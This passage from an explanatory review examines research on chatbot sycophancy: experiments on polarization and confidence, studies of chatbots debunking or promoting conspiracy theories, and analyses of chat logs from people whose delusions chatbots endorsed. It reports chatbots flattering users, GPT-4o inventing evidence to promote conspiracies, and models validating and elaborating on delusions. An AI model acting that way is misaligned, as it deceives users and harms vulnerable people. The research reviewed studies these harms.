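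The more sycophantic version raised certainty by at least as much as the other version and seems to have improved accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not significant. Participants also rated how sure they were that the right choice lay on one side of a fixed threshold, for example above $1.50. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic version widened the gap between the two sides on this question by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 15 per cent, a result that the paper's main text leaves out. So the conclusion that extra sycophancy did not polarize people holds for what they chose, but not for how sure they were that their original side was right.

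That result resembles the car-ban example, in which the woman still answers 6 but feels much surer of it. Real decisions often depend on confidence as well as position, because a person who is surer may stop looking for advice or risk more on the outcome.

None of this measures entrenchment, because nobody showed participants contrary evidence after their final choice to see whether their views would shift. Greater certainty might have made them harder to persuade, or they might have become more certain because they had heard both sides, and stayed just as open to a good argument.

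### What experts expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. About 85 per cent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarize choices. Only six researchers predicted both that the chatbot would depolarize choices and that sycophancy would have the opposite effect.

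The 110 experts who went on to make predictions task by task had the descriptions in front of them and expected polarization of 0.08 standard deviations on average. The survey therefore answers the complaint that no sensible person would have expected harm from these tasks, though it has no bearing on whether the finding is true.

### Other models and the demand for agreement

The result would matter less if the experiment's ordinary chatbot were less sycophantic than most, so the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the other version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

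This comparison covers only first replies to mild statements such as "I'm leaning toward committing to more jobs". It leaves out statements of strong conviction, which increased sycophancy in tests by Dubois and colleagues, and stored user profiles, which increased it in tests by Jain and colleagues.

People did not want more agreement either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, but Naveed and Fain also found that users did not reward extra flattery. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but they were comparing it with less agreeable chatbots, not an ordinary one.

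The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest, so the average result does not appear to hide greater susceptibility among heavy users. Participants were also no more likely to ask for a chat on the tasks where it polarized them.

### Where the result may not carry over

A participant who read about a task a minute earlier still has many opposing arguments to hear and no reputation or friendship at stake, whereas someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years has heard most of the arguments against their view. If new information moderates people, this effect should weaken as they have fewer new arguments left to hear, while the flattery continues. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved, and cite the experiments on politics and quarrels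 as suggestive evidence.

Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions gives some grounds for that caution. Most people who changed their view after talking with the ordinary chatbot moved away from neutral, and confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all four versions of the chatbot. But the study had no control condition without a chat, and stating an opinion twice might have had the same effect. Also, anyone who began at neutral could only move away from it.

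Even so, the decision experiment shows that sycophancy measured in a transcript is a poor predictor of how the conversation will affect the user.

### Dialogues that reduce false beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often hold them firmly and have heard the objections. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced such beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and the chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. It had instructions to change their minds, so it was not an ordinary chatbot, but the experiments show that evidence addressing a committed believer's own reasons can weaken the belief.

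*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tests which parts of that conversation were necessary for it to work. In two experiments, 2,193 people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average initial rating was a little above 80.

| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
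| Informed people, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies to about half the usual length | 13.8 |
| Argued after a warning that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Called the theory false but gave no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

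Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other comparisons were imprecise, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. Still, they suggest that the effect requires neither apparent neutrality nor a friendly conversation. Larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport.

The chatbot with no instruction to persuade comes closest to an ordinary one. It still gave counterarguments, whereas a real assistant might tell the same believer that they had asked a good question. But any assistant that mixed its sympathy with a few solid facts would probably move people in the same direction.

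These experiments also bear on the worry that opposing arguments run out. People who had often heard and discussed counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as those who had not. The effect also did not depend significantly on how strongly people believed the theory or how important it was to them. But people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their beliefs less. Perhaps many believers have heard only bad arguments against their theory, so a well-informed chatbot can still tell them something new.

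A single message had roughly four fifths of the effect of the full dialogue, although the estimate could be as low as 58 per cent. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the first good reply, after which the persuasive effect levels off. Agreement usually contains less new information, so it would be surprising if its effect built up much faster.

The method works less well when facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the participants' own theories fell by about 7 points more than in a group that chatted about something else, and by about 6 points more than in a group that read a list of known facts.

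Later surveys had mixed results. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, but general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

### The same persuasion in reverse

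Whether a chatbot leads people toward or away from the truth can depend on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the chatbot to argue either for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, and it invented evidence when necessary. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

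Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11. In their simulations, Chandra and colleagues also found that a chatbot restricted to facts misleads people less often but can still do harm. The experiment suggests that when the facts mostly point one way, the restriction helps more than the simulations might imply. A sycophantic chatbot has fewer arguments for a false claim if it can't make things up.

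The researchers then presented people with contrary evidence after a chatbot had strengthened their belief, a step that is rare in this literature. A second conversation corrected the false claims in the first, and belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The chatbot had made people more convinced without entrenching the belief. However, the correction came minutes later and told people outright that the chatbot had misled them. A belief that someone has built up with an assistant over weeks, and has perhaps described to friends, may be harder to undo.

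### The political pull of ordinary chatbots

An assistant can also moderate its users' views by having a position of its own. In the recommender models, a fixed moderate item draws in users from both extremes. John Burn-Murdoch made a similar claim about chatbots in "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026), as quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*.

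Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society, which MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. According to an extract in The Living Library, all the most widely used chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards views closer to experts'. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. The news site Hvylya reports that the pattern held when sycophancy was taken into account.

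This is evidence about the direction of chatbots' replies. The survey answers record what people thought but cannot show whether anyone's views changed after talking to a chatbot. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis's methods "at best, questionable", and Brady and Finkel rejected its optimism in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

A steady pull towards the centre also seems hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' finding that some models' political commentary shifts a long way with the user's label or opinion. Both can be true if a model leans towards the user but stops short of the user's own position. For someone on the far left, a reply may shift left and still be milder than what they already think.

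### Weeks of repeated use

All the experiments so far measure the effect of one conversation, or of one on each of several subjects. In the decision experiment, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's views about as much in their last five tasks as in their first five. People therefore didn't become more susceptible as they got used to the chatbot over the hour, but each task raised a new question, so no belief could strengthen from one task to the next.

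In the longest relevant experiment, a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers measured certainty after each conversation, but the group without a chatbot only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, so the trial does not show how certainty would have changed without the chats. The main outcomes were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, self-ratings and where people preferred to go for advice, and none of these tracked a person's position on a particular question.

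Ibrahim and colleagues cite three other recent studies of about the same length, but they cite them for findings on emotional well-being. They leave open whether the effects they did find would grow or level off over months or years. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) likewise acknowledges that it could not examine the gradual influence of repeated, consistent replies, particularly on people who begin with strong convictions.

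No published experiment seems to test accumulation directly. Such an experiment would have to follow one belief through many conversations with an assistant that remembers them, compare the participants with a group that had no chats, and finish by presenting contrary evidence. The moderation that Conlon and Schwardmann found could fade in such a trial once the assistant ran out of new objections, or grow as the person asked better questions.

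## Chat logs and reported cases

The cases behind the public worry about chatbots developed over weeks, in conversations no researcher had planned. The surviving records are clinical reports, a support group's files and the chat logs. They contain the long, repetitive exchanges that the experiments lack.

### One man and eight weeks of ChatGPT

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. He had no personal or family history of mental illness. He gradually began asking it about more personal matters, at first for advice on self-development, and over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United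 States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians about his method before voluntarily entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The man had not been ill before, which makes this more plausible. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and people who are becoming manic tend to sleep less and talk more, so his eight weeks of intense chatbot use could have been an early symptom as well as a cause. The assistant clearly went on agreeing with him as he lost touch with reality, but we can't tell from this case how ill he would have become if it had disagreed, or if he had spent those weeks writing in a diary instead.

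Collecting more cases doesn't remove this difficulty. The best-known collection belongs to the Human Line Project, a support group that Allan Brooks, the recruiter with the theory about numbers, helped found. It had about 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in *The Observer*, counted 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies in the group's collection in April. By early May the group had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report relayed by The Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife*.

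The rise from 376 to 414 in a few weeks is weak evidence that such episodes are becoming more common, because each round of press coverage brings the group to the attention of people whose episodes happened months earlier. One of them, a British sign-maker called Jim, found it through a news article. The people who get in touch have also usually decided already that a chatbot was to blame, and someone who had the same conversations but dismissed them has no reason to write in.

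### Two accounts of the same conversations

Dohnány and colleagues compare these episodes to *folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They propose a feedback loop in which the chatbot's validation is persuasive because it seems impartial and authoritative. They expect the process to affect many people mildly and a few severely. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends to tell them they are wrong. Two of the researchers report similar dynamics in their own patients in British mental health clinics.

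To show that the mechanism could work, researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user and another played a chatbot. The user always began by saying that colleagues had left them out of lunch and asking whether it was deliberate. The researchers varied the user's paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. A chatbot message that was one point more paranoid predicted a user message 0.37 points more paranoid, and the effect in the other direction was 0.45 points.

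These numbers suggest a fairly weak loop. A one-point rise in the user's paranoia would raise the chatbot's by 0.45 points, which would then raise the user's by 0.45 × 0.37, or about 0.17. The effect would last longer if each speaker's paranoia also carried over from its own previous message, which the regressions adjust for. A more serious limitation is that the "user" was a language model, and language models tend to continue a text the way it began. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking, and describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

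The rival view is that new technology supplies the subject matter of delusions without causing them. In the late 1300s, Charles VI of France came to believe he was made of glass, and he wore iron rods in his clothing so that he wouldn't break. Over the next two centuries, as Venetian workshops began producing clear glass, scores of Europeans came to believe the same thing about themselves. Later delusions featured the telegraph, television and 5G. The Pulitzer Center quotes the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak, who accepts this history but thinks chatbots differ from earlier machines because they actively help build the belief.

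That difference is real, but an assistant that eagerly joins in a delusion does not necessarily make anyone more ill than they would have been anyway. Mehta and colleagues add that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative to endorsing it, often fails in therapy. If a sceptical reply would not have helped, a sympathetic one may have done less harm than it seems.

### Four paths of influence

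Mehta and colleagues looked for signs of influence in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, since it would be unethical to assign people at random to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions. They found these people through the Human Line Project and media contacts. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. Others had pseudoscientific theories with mystical elements.

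The logs contain 390,447 messages. A language model labelled each one as endorsing a delusion or not. Endorsing a delusion meant expressing apparent belief in something impossible or wildly implausible, except in a joke or a story. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 28.6 per cent of theirs.

The statistical model predicts each label from the labels before it, using two equations:

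log-odds that a user's message is delusional = user's baseline + 1.25 × (influence from the chatbot) + 1.01 × (influence from the user's own earlier messages)

log-odds that a chatbot's message is delusional = chatbot's baseline + 5.68 × (influence from the user) + 1.25 × (influence from the chatbot's own earlier messages)

The coefficients are averages across the 19 people. Each of the four influences starts at zero when a conversation begins, and then changes by the same rule:

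new influence = e^(−λ) × (old influence + number of new delusional messages).

Here λ is the rate of decay, which differs between the four paths. It is easier to interpret as a half-life, ln 2 / λ, which is the number of messages it takes for half of the influence to disappear. Only messages from the speaker being influenced are counted.

### Two delusional replies in a row

Take the path from chatbot to user, where λ is 0.86, so that e^(−λ) is 0.42. The average user's baseline is −2.98, which corresponds to a 4.8 per cent chance that a message endorses a delusion. Suppose that the chatbot endorses a delusion in two successive replies and then stops, and that the user hasn't endorsed anything so far. (The figures in this table, and the other percentages worked out from the equations below, do not appear in the paper.)

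| The user's next message comes after | Influence | Added to log-odds | Chance that it endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delusional reply | 0 | 0 | 4.8% |
| The first delusional reply | 0.42 | 0.53 | 7.9% |
| The second delusional reply | 0.60 | 0.75 | 9.7% |
| One ordinary reply | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6.5% |
| Another ordinary reply | 0.11 | 0.13 | 5.5% |

The second reply has a larger effect than the first because some of the first reply's influence remains: 0.42 × (0.42 + 1) = 0.60. If three ordinary replies had come between them, almost none of that influence would have remained, and the second reply would have raised the chance to just over 8 per cent.

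The chance levels off at about 11 per cent even with an unbroken run of delusional replies. It can go much higher if the user also endorses the delusion, because the user's own messages add to the total. The chance would approach 72 per cent if both sides endorsed the delusion every time.

This levelling off follows from the formula. With exponential decay and a fixed coefficient, every path has a ceiling, so the model could not have shown unlimited growth even if the logs contained it. The model also treats all endorsements alike, so a user who wonders whether the chatbot might have feelings could get the same label as one who declares that it has chosen them to save humanity.

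### Whose influence is larger

| Path | Coefficient | Half-life, in messages | Effect of one delusional message on the next message | Total effect on all later messages | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

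The last three columns are in log-odds. The "next message" and "total effect" columns come from applying the equations to the average coefficients, and the rest are Mehta and colleagues' estimates.

They describe users' influence on chatbots as strong but brief. A single delusional message from the average user raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7 to 21 per cent. If neither side endorses the delusion again, the chance falls to 9 per cent by the next reply and is almost back to normal by the one after. The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the imbalance, because more than three quarters of the influence has decayed before the chatbot's first reply.

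Chatbots' influence on users is weaker at first than users' influence on chatbots, but it fades more slowly and is the larger of the two by the third message. Even so, half of it disappears within a single message. The average influence in the logs was also larger from chatbot to user (0.38) than from user to chatbot (0.24), although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Going by the table, the chatbots seem to have had more influence overall because they endorsed delusions more often, which has little to do with persistence. They sent 59,822 delusional messages, while the users sent 27,677. Added up over all later messages, one delusional message from a user affected the chatbot more (1.6) than one from the chatbot affected the user (0.9). A developer could change how often a chatbot endorses delusions.

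The 19 people differed surprisingly little in how strongly the chatbot's messages predicted their own. All of them had gone through a delusional episode, so the sample probably leaves out people who are resistant to a chatbot's influence.

### A chatbot that follows itself

Chatbots' influence on their own later messages was by far the largest on average, at 1.09. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by more than seven. Users' influence on their own later messages had an effect that large in only 2.8 per cent of user messages. Once the chatbot's influence on itself had risen, it tended to stay high for 17 messages, compared with 9 for its influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on it.

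After two delusional replies in a row, the chance that the chatbot's next reply will be delusional rises from 7 per cent to about 29 per cent, with no encouragement from the user. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies, the chance is about 80 per cent. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

A chatbot responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the user, so a delusional theme can continue after the user has stopped asking for it. The recommender models don't have this effect. Rossi's news aggregator shows more favourable articles only because the user has clicked on them, and a user who loses interest in a topic soon sees less of it. The anchored model and Chandra's simulations also leave the effect out, because their assistant responds only to the user's current opinion.

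Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, regards agreeableness as the main design feature behind AI-fuelled delusional thinking. If Mehta and colleagues are right, making a chatbot less agreeable would reduce the number of conversations that go wrong but might not fix one that already has. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful message as well as whether it avoids sending one.

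Some of this momentum has more mundane explanations. Some of the conversations began as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief. If a user tells a chatbot at the start to speak as an awakened spirit, all its later messages may sound delusional because of that one instruction. In the model, this pattern would appear as the chatbot's influence on itself, because the model has no other way to represent an instruction that stays in force.

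The momentum also depends on the chatbot. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots on a simulated conversation that grew steadily more delusional. The Pulitzer Center reports that Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions and sometimes elaborated on them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation got worse, apparently because a longer record made the user's crisis easier to recognize. Where the model is known, most of the people in Mehta's logs used GPT-4o, so the flywheel may be specific to a generation of chatbots that developers have since replaced.

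Nicholls also distinguished GPT-4o, which would say yes to a delusional message, from Grok, which would say "yes, and…" and add something of its own. This difference matters for the recommender comparison. In the terms used here, GPT-4o was mirroring and Grok was overshooting, and the anchored model predicts that only overshooting makes a user more extreme. The test can't confirm that prediction, because the user was simulated, but it shows that at least one released chatbot did overshoot.

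### Removing the chatbot's influence on the user

To test the rival view, Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without the path from chatbot to user, so the chatbot could still echo the user's delusions but its messages didn't help predict what the user wrote next. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the labels that occurred. The full model scored −128,698.67 and the reduced one −130,192.91. Twice the difference is about 2,988. Because the full model has three extra parameters, a value of 8 would have been enough for statistical significance at the usual level.

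So the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages provide, but only slightly. Across the 180,921 user messages, the probability the full model gave each label was about 0.8 per cent higher on average. With so many messages, even a small contribution is easy to detect.

Mehta and colleagues also rely on Granger causality, which tests for prediction rather than cause. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past can do. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain in this sense, but the weather drives both. In a chat log, a sleepless night or rising mania might similarly make the user more likely to write delusional messages and also affect the chatbot's replies.

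Errors in the labels make this problem worse. Most human raters disagreed with the labelling program on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional, and the program missed about a fifth of the messages that raters considered delusional. The raters agreed with one another only moderately. Suppose the program misses several messages in which a user is clearly convinced, but catches the chatbot's replies echoing them. The labels on the replies then record a conviction that is missing from the user's own labels, so they will help to predict the user's next message even if the replies had no effect on it.

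The program also took the three preceding messages into account when labelling each message. It would probably not label "tell me more" as endorsing a delusion after a sober answer, but it might after a mystical one. If so, some of the apparent influence from chatbot to user came from the labelling. Relabelling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies hidden would test this, though short messages would be harder to interpret.

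The chatbots may still have influenced their users. The comparison rules out only a simple version of the rival view, in which the user's labelled messages contain everything relevant about the user's state of mind. It does not rule out a more careful version, in which an illness drives both sides of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that predicting later messages is necessary but not sufficient for causation, though they also call their results the first quantitative evidence that these conversations can form feedback loops. In a short summary on their project's website, they say more cautiously that the evidence is "consistent with feedback loops".

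A written endorsement is also an imperfect sign of belief. People sometimes play along with a chatbot, and people who are certain of something may stop mentioning it. The analysis measures how often delusional statements appear, not how confident people were or how they would have reacted to contrary evidence. Someone on the path that Mehta and colleagues call "belief entrenchment" could return to a theory over many messages and still abandon it when a friend pointed out the flaw. The analysis did not model what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected the user, which would have been closer to a test of entrenchment.

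Finally, the model resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't capture effects that build up across conversations, whether through the chatbot's stored memory or the user's own memory.

### How common these conversations are

The 19 people in Mehta's study donated their logs to research on chatbot harm, so the proportions in those logs can't be generalised to ordinary use. In the largest study of ordinary use, researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, as Irish Tech News reports. They looked for "disempowerment", which includes what they call reality distortion. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, severe disempowerment occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which would be fewer than 1,500 in total.

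In Mehta's logs, by comparison, more than a quarter of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion. That figure counts messages while Anthropic's counts conversations, and the two come mostly from different companies' chatbots, but the gap is so wide that the selected logs must be very unusual. The Anthropic figure also covers only severe cases. It would not include an assistant telling a user they were right to be annoyed with their sister, and such mild validation could be far more common.

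A rate per conversation can't be turned into a number of people. If severe cases were spread evenly at one in a thousand, someone who had three conversations a day could expect about one a year. In Mehta's logs, a conversation that has turned delusional tends to remain so, and the same person often comes back to it, which suggests that severe cases are not spread evenly. A few people may account for most of the severe conversations, while nearly everyone else has none.

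In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is more than 1,300 times the number of cases in the files of the Human Line Project, a support group. OpenAI has said that its figure may change significantly, and Pulitzer Center notes that the company has not explained how it detects delusions in conversations. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people a chatbot has made delusional. OpenAI's includes many people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because some people are psychotic or manic in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and the Human Line Project's leaves out nearly everyone who never came forward.

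A third approach uses hospital records, which come from clinicians and include patients who have never heard of a support group. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of electronic records at one large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61 per cent of those cases, the patient was in a first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may help to bring on first episodes, or people may be most open to a chatbot's validation before they have learned to recognize their symptoms. The figure could also reflect age, since first episodes usually happen to young adults, who may use chatbots more than older patients do. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many patients of the same age and diagnosis used chatbots as heavily without getting worse.
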